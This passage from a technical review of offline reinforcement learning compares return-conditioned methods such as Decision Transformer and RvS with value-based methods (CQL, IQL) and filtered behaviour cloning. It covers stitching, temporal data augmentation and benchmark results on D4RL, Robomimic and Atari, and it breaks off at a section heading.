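Ghugare and colleagues study policies that take either a goal or a return as input. They treat combinations of state and input that never occur in the data as a problem of generalisation. In their example, the data come from two policies. One always travels from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. State 2 and goal 4 never appear in the same trajectory, so a supervised learner trained on pairs of states and goals has no example of how to get from 2 to 4, even though the two routes cross at state 3.

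More trajectories from the same policies would not help, because the pair (2, 4) has probability zero in training. The usual guarantees of supervised learning therefore don't cover it. Ghugare and colleagues call the ability to handle such pairs *combinatorial generalisation*. A behaviour clone, by contrast, would get from 2 to 4 about half the time, because it mixes the two policies' actions at state 3.

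D4RL is a poor test of this ability. Its maze datasets were meant to require stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most pairs of starting points and goals in the tests also occur in the training data. A high AntMaze score is therefore weak evidence that a method can stitch.

They built new datasets for the same mazes, three with a rolling ball and three with the four-legged robot. Each policy used to collect data stayed in its own region, the regions overlapped only slightly, and the tests required routes from one region to another. They also varied the starting points and goals within each region. In the original data, the direction of travel often depended on location alone, so a network could learn to move right along the top corridor without considering the goal.

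Decision Transformer and RvS, both conditioned on goals in these mazes, did poorly on the new routes. Ten times as much data barely improved Decision Transformer on the ball mazes, and adding layers had no effect.

Another test used returns as targets. In a simulated 3D world, the agent gets 1 point for collecting each of two keys. In every trajectory in the data, it collects only one key, and the user asks for a return of 2. The target itself is new to the network, as a return of 8 would be in the courier example.

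When a network did succeed on an unseen combination, a shortcut could explain the success. Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer ten times on a small problem with five states, and three of the ten networks completed the unseen route. Those three had learned always to go up from the starting state, whatever the goal. The other seven had learned always to go right when the goal was state 4, whatever the state. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten networks failed. In a problem with seven states, the same kind of change reduced the successes from ten out of ten to none. The successful networks had not used one of their inputs, much as RvS seems not to have used its target on stitch-easy.

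### Adding the missing combinations to the data

If the training data lack certain combinations, one remedy is to create them. Ghugare and colleagues do this with *temporal data augmentation*, which changes the goals in some of the training examples:

1. Before training, the program sorts all states in the dataset into groups of nearby states.
2. For each training example, it takes a state, the recorded action and a goal that the trajectory reached later.
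3. Half the time, it looks for another state in the same group as the goal, which may belong to a different trajectory.
4. It picks a state that comes later in that other trajectory and makes it the new goal. The recorded action stays the same.

In the five-state example, the data show that going up from state 2 leads to state 3. The other policy passes through state 3 and continues to state 4. The program can therefore add an example in which going up from state 2 is the correct action for goal 4. The network then trains on the combination that was missing from its data, without any Bellman backups.

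The augmentation improved the success rate of RvS on five of the six new maze datasets. It also helped RvS on all four tasks with image inputs, including the one with the two keys, and Decision Transformer on three of them. The largest improvement was a factor of 2.5.

The method depends on a good measure of distance between states. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have similar coordinates, but an agent can't step from one to the other, so the program could create an example with the wrong action. Ghugare and colleagues found that simple distances worked surprisingly well even for images, but they don't expect this to hold in general. Their theory also covers only one switch between trajectories for each new goal, while some routes need several. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) returns to value estimates instead,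 giving the supervised policy maximised Q-values. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several other methods designed for stitching.

### Are Bellman backups necessary?

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether stitching requires Bellman backups. They point out that trajectories rarely cross exactly in realistic problems. An ant walking on a sheet of paper will often cross its own path, but a fly in a room almost never will. So even a value-based method must generalise, by giving similar values to similar states, to combine two trajectories.

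They compared methods that use Bellman backups with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn Q-values directly from the returns of whole trajectories. The agents had to move boxes around a grid. In one setting, some boxes were already in place during training, but in the test the agent had to move them all. The Monte Carlo methods often did about as well there as the methods with backups. In another setting, agents trained on moves between neighbouring quarters of the grid, then had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even agents trained with backups could fail when they reached arrangements they had never seen. Overall, backups helped slightly, but enlarging the value network helped both kinds of method much more.

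This weakens the claim that only Bellman backups can produce stitching, but it doesn't show that return conditioning can. The Monte Carlo agents still learned Q-values and preferred actions with high Q-values, and they trained online, where they could collect new data. The finding that size helps doesn't contradict the result for Decision Transformer, because the first came from enlarging a network that estimates values and the second from enlarging one that imitates actions. Ghugare and colleagues tested size only on mazes with goals, so it remains unclear whether a much larger network could reach a return that no trajectory in its data achieved.

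## How does it compare with value-based methods on benchmarks?

In direct comparisons on simulated robots with dense rewards, conservative Q-learning (CQL) beats Decision Transformer by a few points. Decision Transformer does better in some tests with delayed rewards or few human demonstrations, but much worse in mazes. The first published comparison, from 2021, was more favourable to Decision Transformer.

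### The 2021 scores

For each of four Atari games, Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of an online DQN agent's experience. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning with the same transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
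| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues describe their method as competitive with CQL on three of the four games. On Qbert, CQL scored almost seven times as much. Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain, because its score had a standard deviation of 97.5 over three training runs. On Seaquest, both methods played far below the professional's level. The last column shows that the return input nearly doubled the score on Breakout and helped on Pong, but made no clear difference on the other two games.

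On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9. Chen and colleagues also made three datasets for Reacher, a goal-reaching task with sparse rewards. Across all twelve datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 69.2 and CQL averaged 54.2.

### The same comparison with CQL run again

Chen and colleagues copied their CQL scores for Atari and the locomotion tasks from the 2020 CQL paper instead of running CQL themselves. D4RL has several versions, and Emmons and colleagues explain that version 2 of the locomotion datasets fixes problems in version 0, so scores from the two are not comparable. They discarded published CQL scores from version 0 and ran CQL again on version 2 with the original code and settings, but kept Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer scores as version 2 results. The 2021 table by Chen and colleagues therefore probably compares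 Decision Transformer on version 2 with CQL on version 0.

In the new runs, CQL averaged 80.6 on the nine datasets, ahead of Decision Transformer. Most of the increase came from three datasets: Hopper medium-replay (from 48.6 to 97.8), Walker2d medium-replay (from 26.7 to 86.1), and HalfCheetah medium-expert (from 62.4 to 85.8). Differences in code may also have contributed.

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran both methods themselves, with five training runs each. Their results agree closely with the corrected comparison:

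| Locomotion data | Decision Transformer, Chen and colleagues | CQL, Emmons and colleagues | Decision Transformer, Bhargava and colleagues | CQL, Bhargava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 78.4 |
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 99.1 | 103.6 | 105.4 |
| Average | 74.7 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 83.6 |

CQL's lead comes mainly from the medium-replay data, where one would expect stitching to help, although these scores don't prove that stitching caused the lead. The two methods score about the same on the medium-expert data.

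Even a simple method can score very differently from one paper to another. On Walker2d medium-expert, behaviour cloning scored 36.6 for Chen and colleagues, 38.0 for Bhargava and colleagues, and 107.5 for Emmons and colleagues, who had tuned it carefully. Rawat warns that small implementation choices can decide whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges. A gap of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

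### Does the transformer matter?

RvS, the plain network of Emmons and colleagues, averaged 71.7 on the same nine datasets when conditioned on returns, only 3 points below Decision Transformer. It is simpler than Decision Transformer but not smaller. The connections between its two hidden layers alone have about 1.05 million weights, while the Decision Transformer that Bhargava and colleagues used on D4RL has 730,000 parameters in total. The result therefore suggests that these tasks don't need attention, but it doesn't suggest that a small model is enough.

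Bhargava and colleagues found no benefit on D4RL from a context longer than one step. On Atari, longer contexts helped, and the best length was 64 steps.

They also used *Robomimic*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot manipulates objects, to separate the effect of the transformer from that of the return. One dataset contains 200 demonstrations per task by a single skilled operator. Another contains 300 trajectories per task from an agent at various stages of its training. The table gives success rates in per cent. All three models received only the current step as input.

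| Task and data | Cloning, plain network | Cloning, transformer | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, human | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square, human | 78.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Transport, human | 29.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Lift, machine, sparse reward | 65.3 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine, sparse reward | 64.7 | 48.7 | 92.8 |

The human demonstrations have almost identical returns, so the return input gives the model no useful information, and Decision Transformer performs like a transformer trained by plain cloning. On the two harder tasks, the plain network does better than both. The machine data contain both good and bad attempts, and adding the return raises the transformer's success rate on Can from 48.7% to 92.8%, so the gain comes from the return rather than the architecture.

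### Random data, mazes and kitchens

D4RL also has locomotion data from a random policy. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, CQL averaged 10.1 on these datasets, Decision Transformer 3.9, return-conditioned RvS 3.8 and behaviour cloning 2.9. None of these policies is useful, and most of CQL's lead comes from HalfCheetah, where it scored 18.6. Still, the ranking fits the theory, because random behaviour rarely produces high returns for a return-conditioned model to learn from.

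AntMaze and Kitchen gave more surprising results. The table averages the scores over the datasets of each size or type.

| Method | AntMaze, small | AntMaze, medium | AntMaze, large | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RvS, conditioned on a goal | 63 | 63 | 35 | 54 |
| RvS, conditioned on a return | 67 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Decision Transformer | 58 | 1 | 0 | – |
| CQL, published scores | 79 | 57 | 15 | 48 |
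| CQL, run again | 34 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| TD3+BC, published scores | 75 | 7 | 0 | – |

RvS had the highest average over all the mazes when it was given a goal as input. But this requires the user to know what earns the reward, which the value-based methods had to learn. When given only a target return, the same network nearly always failed in the medium and large mazes. Even the goal-conditioned scores are weak evidence of stitching, because Ghugare and colleagues found that test routes overlapped with training routes.

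In Kitchen, conditioning on a return did far worse than behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and averaged 51.5. Emmons and colleagues speculate that goals carry spatial information that helps the network generalise. This might explain why goals work better than returns, but not why adding a return to the input makes the policy so much worse than plain cloning.

CQL's results can be hard to reproduce, as its two rows show. Its published average over all six AntMaze datasets is 50.6, but its average in the new runs is 11.4. The published scores use version 0 of the datasets, which has errors in its end-of-episode markers. Early tests by Emmons and colleagues suggest that such errors have little effect on value-based methods, so the gap probably has other causes. Whether a method beats CQL on AntMaze can therefore depend on which CQL scores are used.

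### Twenty-five demonstrations or five thousand

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their theory on D4RL datasets with very different properties. They compared two return-conditioned methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, with two value-based ones, IQL and TD3+BC. The value-based methods did better on most of these datasets. The gap was largest on AntMaze, where the behaviour policy is very random and few trajectories are worth repeating as a whole. Return conditioning failed badly in the larger mazes.

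The ranking changed on the human Pen data. These 25 demonstrations have high returns but cover few states, so a value-based method has to estimate the values of many situations it has never seen. TD3+BC became very unstable. IQL remained stable and performed about as well as the return-conditioned methods overall, but Decision Transformer beat it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer's memory of earlier steps may have helped, since human demonstrators don't always act on the current state alone.

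On the expert Pen data, which have 5,000 trajectories, the value-based methods recovered. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to the better coverage from having 200 times as many trajectories. But these trajectories also come from a trained policy rather than from people, so the two datasets differ in both size and source. Training on 25 of the expert trajectories would show how much of the difference is due to the amount of data.

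Each score in these experiments is an average of only three training runs, and the paper reports the best of four settings for each method. Bhargava and colleagues also tested the human Pen data, with five runs. Behaviour cloning scored 85.7, Decision Transformer 78.4 and CQL 72.5. The scores vary too much between runs to separate behaviour cloning from Decision Transformer, so conditioning on the return may not help with demonstrations this good.

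### When the reward arrives late

To compare dense and sparse rewards, Bhargava and colleagues moved all the reward in each locomotion trajectory to its last step, leaving the states and actions unchanged. Decision Transformer's average score fell only from 77.5 to 76.6, but CQL's fell from 83.6 to 40.8, barely above behaviour cloning's 38.7.

The likely cause, as in the 2019 experiments with delayed rewards, is that backups have to carry the reward back over many steps. Moving the reward to the end also causes a more basic problem for CQL. In the two operators' courier log, the bridge now gets a reward of 5 and the detour a reward of 3, because each includes the penalty for the road before it. The junction is worth 5, so the backups assign 5 to both roads and no longer show that the short one is better. The final reward depends on which road the robot took, but the state doesn't record this,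 so the problem is no longer a Markov decision process.

Bhargava and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a test on Maze2D, in which an agent moves through a maze. Its sparse and dense rewards both depend only on the current situation. CQL won with either:

| Maze2D reward | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 27.9 | 49.6 |
| Sparse | 6.7 | 19.9 |

Decision Transformer lost about three quarters of its score with the sparse reward, and CQL lost 60%. Bhargava and colleagues attribute CQL's lead in mazes to stitching. Their general advice to prefer Decision Transformer for sparse rewards therefore holds for artificially delayed rewards, but not for every task with few rewards.

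The machine-generated Robomimic data offer some further support for the advice. Averaged over Lift and Can, Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of attempts with sparse rewards and CQL in 30%. But the gap was nearly as wide with dense rewards, at 90% and 35%. CQL almost never succeeded on Can with either reward, so something other than sparsity must have caused most of its failures there.

### More data, worse data and noise

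Bhargava and colleagues sorted the dense-reward locomotion trajectories by return and trained each method on different fractions of the best or worst ones. CQL needed only about the top 5% of the data to reach its highest score, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. On medium-replay data, CQL became worse as the fraction grew from 20% to 80% and included poorer trajectories. Decision Transformer never became worse with more data, probably because its return input helps it distinguish good trajectories from bad ones.

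When Bhargava and colleagues started from the worst trajectories instead, Decision Transformer learned 33% faster on average than CQL on medium-replay data. The two performed similarly on medium-expert data, where even the worst trajectories are fairly good. The researchers conclude that Decision Transformer can be slightly better with very poor data, which seems to conflict with CQL's lead on random data. One possible reason for the difference is that the worst medium-replay trajectories come from an agent that was learning, so they still contain some useful behaviour.

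With delayed rewards, CQL learned more from the worst 10% of trajectories in medium-expert data than from the best 10%. The best trajectories all have similar returns, so CQL can learn little from them about which actions make a difference.

In another test, the researchers doubled the size of each dataset by adding random actions. They either ran a random policy from the start of the task or inserted single random actions into a trained agent's runs. On average, Decision Transformer and CQL each lost less than 10% of their performance, and behaviour cloning generally lost more. But CQL's results varied widely. On the human Robomimic data, its success rate fell sharply on Lift and nearly doubled on Can. Decision Transformer was steadier, which matters to a user who can't test the policy before using it.

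### Human demonstrations and longer tasks

On human demonstrations in Robomimic, behaviour cloning was the best method. The table averages success rates over Lift, Can and Square for three of the datasets:

| Demonstrators | Average length of a demonstration | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled operator | 105 steps | 91.3 | 83.1 | 45.6 |
| Operators of mixed skill | 194 steps | 79.6 | 72.2 | 26.5 |
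| Only the least skilled operators | 269 steps | 59.5 | 52.4 | 5.8 |

The reward in these datasets arrives at the end, so longer demonstrations are usually clumsier. In Bhargava and colleagues' results, CQL loses almost nine tenths of its success rate as demonstrations get longer, while the other two methods lose about a third, although the paper says that all the methods deteriorate similarly.

A longer task has a similar effect. With the skilled operator's data, success rates fell for all three methods as the tasks became longer:

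| Task | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Can | 95.3 | 96.0 | 38.0 |
| Square | 78.7 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Transport | 29.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

After the researchers added random data, Decision Transformer did best on the longer tasks and behaviour cloning did poorly. Conditioning on the return is useful here because the dataset now mixes good and bad behaviour. But the four tasks also differ in difficulty, so length alone may not explain the decline.

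### Disturbances and larger robots

Bhargava and colleagues also added random disturbances to the trained policies' actions. With moderate disturbances and medium-expert training data, all three methods lost about the same share of their performance. With larger and more frequent disturbances and medium-replay data, CQL was more robust.

This experiment only measures how well a trained policy recovers from a push. It doesn't test the main weakness of return conditioning in random environments. The training data came from deterministic simulators, so no recorded trajectory had a high return because of a lucky transition.

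The researchers tested larger state spaces with Humanoid, a robot whose state has 376 dimensions, compared with 11 or 17 for the other locomotion robots. They conclude that the larger state space hurts all methods about equally, but this depends on their choice of the medium-expert dataset, where CQL scored 54.1 and Decision Transformer 52.6. CQL had a clear lead on the other two Humanoid datasets, with 49.5 against 23.7 on medium data and 63.7 against 53.4 on expert data.

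### More data or a larger model?

Bhargava and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on the four Atari games to see whether it improves with scale, as language models have. Five times as much data multiplied the average score by 2.5, and scores kept rising up to 1.5 million recorded steps. Adding layers, from 6 up to 64, did not help by itself. Lengthening the model's internal vectors from 256 to 1,024 cut the Breakout score from 289 to 60. Enlarging the model and the dataset together gave a small extra gain over enlarging the dataset alone.

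This experiment did not include CQL, so it can't show which method benefits more from scale. Bhargava and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aviral Kumar and others in which CQL did better than Decision Transformer on suboptimal Atari data with dense rewards.

### A 2025 comparison with two value-based methods

Decision Transformer had more than 2,000 citations by June 2025, according to *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) compared it with CQL and IQL on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot has to walk efficiently. For the sparse-reward version, they gave a reward of 1 to the quarter of trajectories with the highest returns and 0 to the rest.

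| Ant data | Decision Transformer, dense | CQL, dense | IQL, dense | Decision Transformer, sparse | CQL, sparse | IQL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
| Medium-expert | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| Expert | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 |
| Average | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

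With dense rewards, the value-based methods CQL and IQL both score higher on average than Decision Transformer. With sparse rewards, Decision Transformer and CQL score about the same, and IQL scores lower. Many individual differences are small compared with the variation across the four training runs.

Caunhye and Jeewa conclude that Decision Transformer is less sensitive to how often rewards arrive. This is true of its average score but not of the individual datasets, since its score falls by 22 points on medium-replay data and rises by 30 on medium-expert data. The rise may be due to the new reward, which marks the best trajectories with a 1. A user can then ask for a 1 instead of choosing a suitable number of points.

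CQL lost only about 8% of its average score in Caunhye and Jeewa's experiments, but half in those of Bhargava and colleagues. Caunhye and Jeewa took their settings for CQL and IQL from a paper on learning from sparse offline data, while Bhargava and colleagues used reference settings without changing them for delayed rewards. The robots and the sparse rewards also differed, but tuning may explain some of CQL's larger loss in the 2023 experiments of Bhargava and colleagues.

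Decision Transformer took the longest to train, at 7.5 hours, compared with 5 for CQL and 2 for IQL.

### Which method won under which conditions

Each row in the following table is based on at most five training runs per method. "Not retuned" means the researchers used existing settings without adapting them to the changed data.

| Data condition | Better method | Source and reservations |
|---|---|---|
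| Dense rewards, locomotion | CQL, by about 6 points; mostly on medium-replay data | Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs; Emmons and colleagues agree, using copied Decision Transformer scores |
| Dense rewards, Ant | IQL, then CQL | Caunhye and Jeewa, 4 runs; one robot |
| All reward moved to the last step | Decision Transformer, by 36 points | Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs; CQL not retuned; no longer a Markov decision process |
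| Naturally sparse reward, Maze2D | CQL | Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs; also a test of stitching |
| Random behaviour, locomotion | CQL, at a very low level | Emmons and colleagues; unequal tuning: RvS tuned, Decision Transformer on default settings |
| AntMaze, medium and large, target return only | IQL and TD3+BC | Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 3 runs; best of 4 settings |
| AntMaze, medium and large, goal known | Goal-conditioned RvS | Emmons and colleagues; unequal tuning and extra information for RvS |
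| 25 human demonstrations, Pen | Decision Transformer over IQL; behaviour cloning about level with Decision Transformer | Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 3 runs, best of 4 settings; Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs |
| 5,000 expert trajectories, Pen | Value-based methods regain their performance | Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 3 runs; the source of the data also differs |
| Human demonstrations, Robomimic | Behaviour cloning, then Decision Transformer | Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs |
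| Machine-generated attempts, Robomimic | Decision Transformer | Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs; CQL nearly always failed on one of two tasks |
| Poor data and strong disturbances at test time | CQL | Bhargava and colleagues, 5 runs; no luck in the training data |
| Atari, 1% of the data | No clear winner; CQL far ahead on Qbert | Chen and colleagues, 3 runs; CQL scores copied from another paper |

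## Is it more than copying the best trajectories?

Filtered behaviour cloning keeps only the recorded trajectories with the highest returns and trains a policy to imitate them. It has no return input and does no Bellman backups, so it is the natural control for return conditioning. If Decision Transformer can't beat it, the return input may only help by picking out good examples. The two methods scored about the same on simulated robots with plenty of data, but Decision Transformer did much better on Atari, where data were scarcer.

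### Labels and filters

If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful trajectory, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a success and 0 at every step of a failure. Conditioning on a return of 1 therefore selects the same actions as deleting the failures and imitating what remains. With unlimited data, both methods learn exactly the same policy, so any difference between them must come from how real networks learn from limited data.

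Graded returns carry more information. In the courier log with a single operator, 24 of every 100 trips take the short road and the bridge, for a return of 8. A filter that keeps only these trips leaves 24 examples of the bridge. Another 36 trips take the long road and the bridge, for a return of only 5. In both groups, the return-to-go at the junction is 9. A return-conditioned network can use the good second half of a mediocre trip, so it has 60 examples that link a return-to-go of 9 with the bridge.

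A filter can also remove every example of some situations. If half of the deliveries started at the junction and 60% of those took the bridge, 30% of the log would have a return of 9. The best quarter of the log would then contain no trips from the depot, and the clone would have to extrapolate there. A return-conditioned policy would still have examples from the depot for a target of 5.

### The percentile experiments of 2021

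Chen and colleagues introduced this control as *percentile behaviour cloning*. They ranked the steps in each dataset by episode return and cloned the top 10%, 25%, 40% or 100%. A smaller percentage gives the network better examples but less data to generalise from. The D4RL rows below are averages over Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the added Reacher task.

| Data | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All |
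|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, medium | 58.9 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| D4RL, medium-replay | 51.0 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the medium data, filtering made little difference, probably because one policy produced all the trajectories. On the medium-replay data, cloning only the top 10% scored nearly three times as high as plain cloning and slightly higher than Decision Transformer. The paper gives averages across all eight datasets of 56.1 for Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning the top 10%, but its eight individual scores for Decision Transformer average 54.9. Cloning with the best percentage for each dataset beat Decision Transformer on six of the eight. The clearest exception was Hopper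 medium-replay, where Decision Transformer scored 82.7 and the best cloning result was 70.6.

On Atari, every filter did worse than plain cloning, and Decision Transformer beat every filter on all games except Qbert. Chen and colleagues suggest that with little data, Decision Transformer gains by learning from all the trajectories, even those far from the target return. The number of steps can't fully explain the results, since a tenth of the Atari data is 50,000 steps, while a tenth of a medium-replay dataset is at most about 40,000. But an Atari network probably needs more examples because it has to learn from images, whereas a network for the simulated robots receives a short list of numbers.

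Chen and colleagues don't consider percentile cloning a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires running the resulting policies in the environment. Return conditioning has the same problem, since Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return for every task. Neither method has this problem when the reward only marks success or failure, because the user can clone only the successful trajectories or condition on a return of 1.

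Chen and colleagues tested such a case with the Key-to-Door task. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from random actions.

| Training data | Decision Transformer | Cloning of successes only | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trajectories | 71.8% | 69.9% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
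| 10,000 trajectories | 94.6% | 95.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so the filtered clone in the first row learned from about 31 of the 1,000 trajectories. Decision Transformer trained on all 1,000 and did about as well, so it seems to have learned very little from the failures.

### Mazes and kitchens

Emmons and colleagues tuned filtered cloning as thoroughly as their own method, RvS. They trained it on the top 10% of trajectories for locomotion and Kitchen, and on only the successful ones for AntMaze.

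| Data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | RvS, conditioned on a return | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, nine datasets | 74.0 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| AntMaze, medium and large | 35.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Kitchen, complete | 4.0 | – | 1.5 | 65.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 66.0 | – | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 40.0 | – | 1.1 | 51.5 |

The locomotion scores confirm the 2021 result. The AntMaze scores are harder to explain, because a trajectory there returns either 0 or 1, so ideal versions of the two approaches would behave the same way. Yet the filtered clone reached the goal in about a third of its attempts, and the return-conditioned networks almost never did. Tuning may account for part of the gap, because Decision Transformer ran with its default settings. The label may be a problem for RvS, because a single point at the goal barely changes the average future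 reward early in a long episode. A lack of stitching can't fully explain why return conditioning fails in these mazes, since copying whole successful trajectories works much better.

In the Kitchen results, filtering does harm on the "complete" dataset, where every demonstration solves the whole task. The filter discards good examples and leaves only about 370 of 3,680 steps. On the "partial" dataset, where only some demonstrations solve the task, filtering raises the score from 38.0 to 66.0.

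Emmons and colleagues also varied the target for an RvS policy trained on Walker2d medium-expert data, which mixes the output of two policies. The trained policy's returns clustered around the levels of those two policies, with none in between. Emmons and colleagues conclude that RvS seems to imitate a subset of the demonstrations without an explicit filter.

### A bound for filtered cloning

Brandfonbrener and colleagues extend their theory to filtered cloning. Let ρ be the fraction of trajectories that the filter keeps, and g_ρ the lowest return among them. With unlimited data, the clone learns

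π_ρ(a | s) = β(a | s) · P(g ≥ g_ρ | s, a) / P(g ≥ g_ρ | s)

where g is the return of the whole trajectory. This is the reweighting formula for return conditioning, with "at least g_ρ" in place of an exact return. The guarantee changes just as little:

g_ρ − J(π_ρ) ≤ ε · (1/α_ρ + 2) · H²

From every starting state, the behaviour policy must reach g_ρ or more with probability at least α_ρ. Filtering is therefore just as vulnerable to luck. In the earlier choice between a safe return of 0.9 and a gamble on a return of 1, winning gambles make up 5% of the episodes, so a policy cloned from the top 5% would always gamble.

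With N trajectories, the cost of imperfect learning is

J(π_ρ) − J(π̂) ≤ O( C_ρ · H² · ( √c · (log(|Π|/δ) / (ρN))^(1/4) + √ε_approx ) )

C_ρ limits how much more often the ideal filtered policy visits a state than the kept trajectories do. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the bound for return conditioning. (The paper's appendix prints (1 − ρ)N, apparently by mistake, since its main text uses ρN.)

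The main difference between filtered cloning and return conditioning is the amount of data each learns from. If the filter keeps the best 10% of 1,000 trajectories (ρ = 0.1), the filtered clone learns from 100 and the return-conditioned network learns from all 1,000. But the return-conditioned network has to fit a harder function, which may require a larger model, and that could cancel some of the benefit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better when low-return trajectories still contain useful information about how to act.

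The bounds alone don't establish this advantage. If α and ρ are both 0.1, the factor 1/α multiplies the error bound for return conditioning by 10, while the smaller dataset multiplies the bound for filtering by only 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. But the factor of 10 is a worst case and doesn't account for generalisation from other returns, so experiments are needed to find out whether poor trajectories help a real network.

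### The 2025 comparison

Omori, Dong and Ross addressed this question in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2025 workshop paper. They followed the set-up of Bhargava and colleagues, who had recommended Decision Transformer for sparse rewards but had not compared it with filtered cloning. The tests used the nine locomotion datasets, with all the reward moved to the last step, and the machine-generated Robomimic data for Lift and Can, with a reward of 1 for success.

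The filter kept the top 10% of the locomotion trajectories and all the successful Robomimic ones. The clone was a plain network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Omori and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data, to test whether it benefits from the poor trajectories. The table gives normalised scores for locomotion and success rates in per cent for Lift and Can, averaged over five training runs.

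| Data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer, filtered data | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 60.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 69.4 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.6 | 104.3 | 98.0 | 29.4 |
| Locomotion average | 78.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 40.8 |
| Lift | 94 | 92 | 93 | 60 |
| Can | 84 | 79 | 89 | 0 |

Filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine locomotion datasets and on both Robomimic tasks, where its average success rate was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for Decision Transformer. It used roughly 500,000 parameters, compared with a million, and trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer is not preferable when rewards are sparse.

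The evidence that filtered cloning scores higher is weak. Its locomotion average is 2.8 points above Decision Transformer's, while the typical standard deviation between training runs is about 6 points for each method. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Most of the lead also comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where filtered cloning scored 93.5 and Decision Transformer 71.6. Without that dataset, the average lead would be 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite order on it, with 78.5 for Decision Transformer under delayed rewards and 70.6 for cloning the top 10%.

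Bhargava and colleagues' own scores for Decision Transformer, 76.6 on locomotion and 88.2% on Robomimic, reduce filtered cloning's lead to less than 2 points on locomotion and less than 1 point on Robomimic. The two methods are best regarded as tied on these tasks. A tie still favours filtered cloning because it is simpler, takes less compute to train and has no target return to set.

Omori and colleagues ran no experiments with dense rewards, but their clone's score of 78.2 still applies because the filter depends only on total returns, which are the same whether rewards are dense or sparse. That score roughly matches the 77.5 that Bhargava and colleagues measured for Decision Transformer with dense rewards, while CQL makes better use of the individual rewards and scores 83.6.

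The paper seems to have received no direct published reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, takes a similar view of the method. It calls Decision Transformer "closer to conditional behavior cloning" than to Bellman learning and warns that it inherits the limits of its dataset. Omori and colleagues limit their question to robot tasks in which the policy receives the raw state, so the 2021 Atari experiments remain the main evidence on the other side.

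### Do the poor trajectories help?

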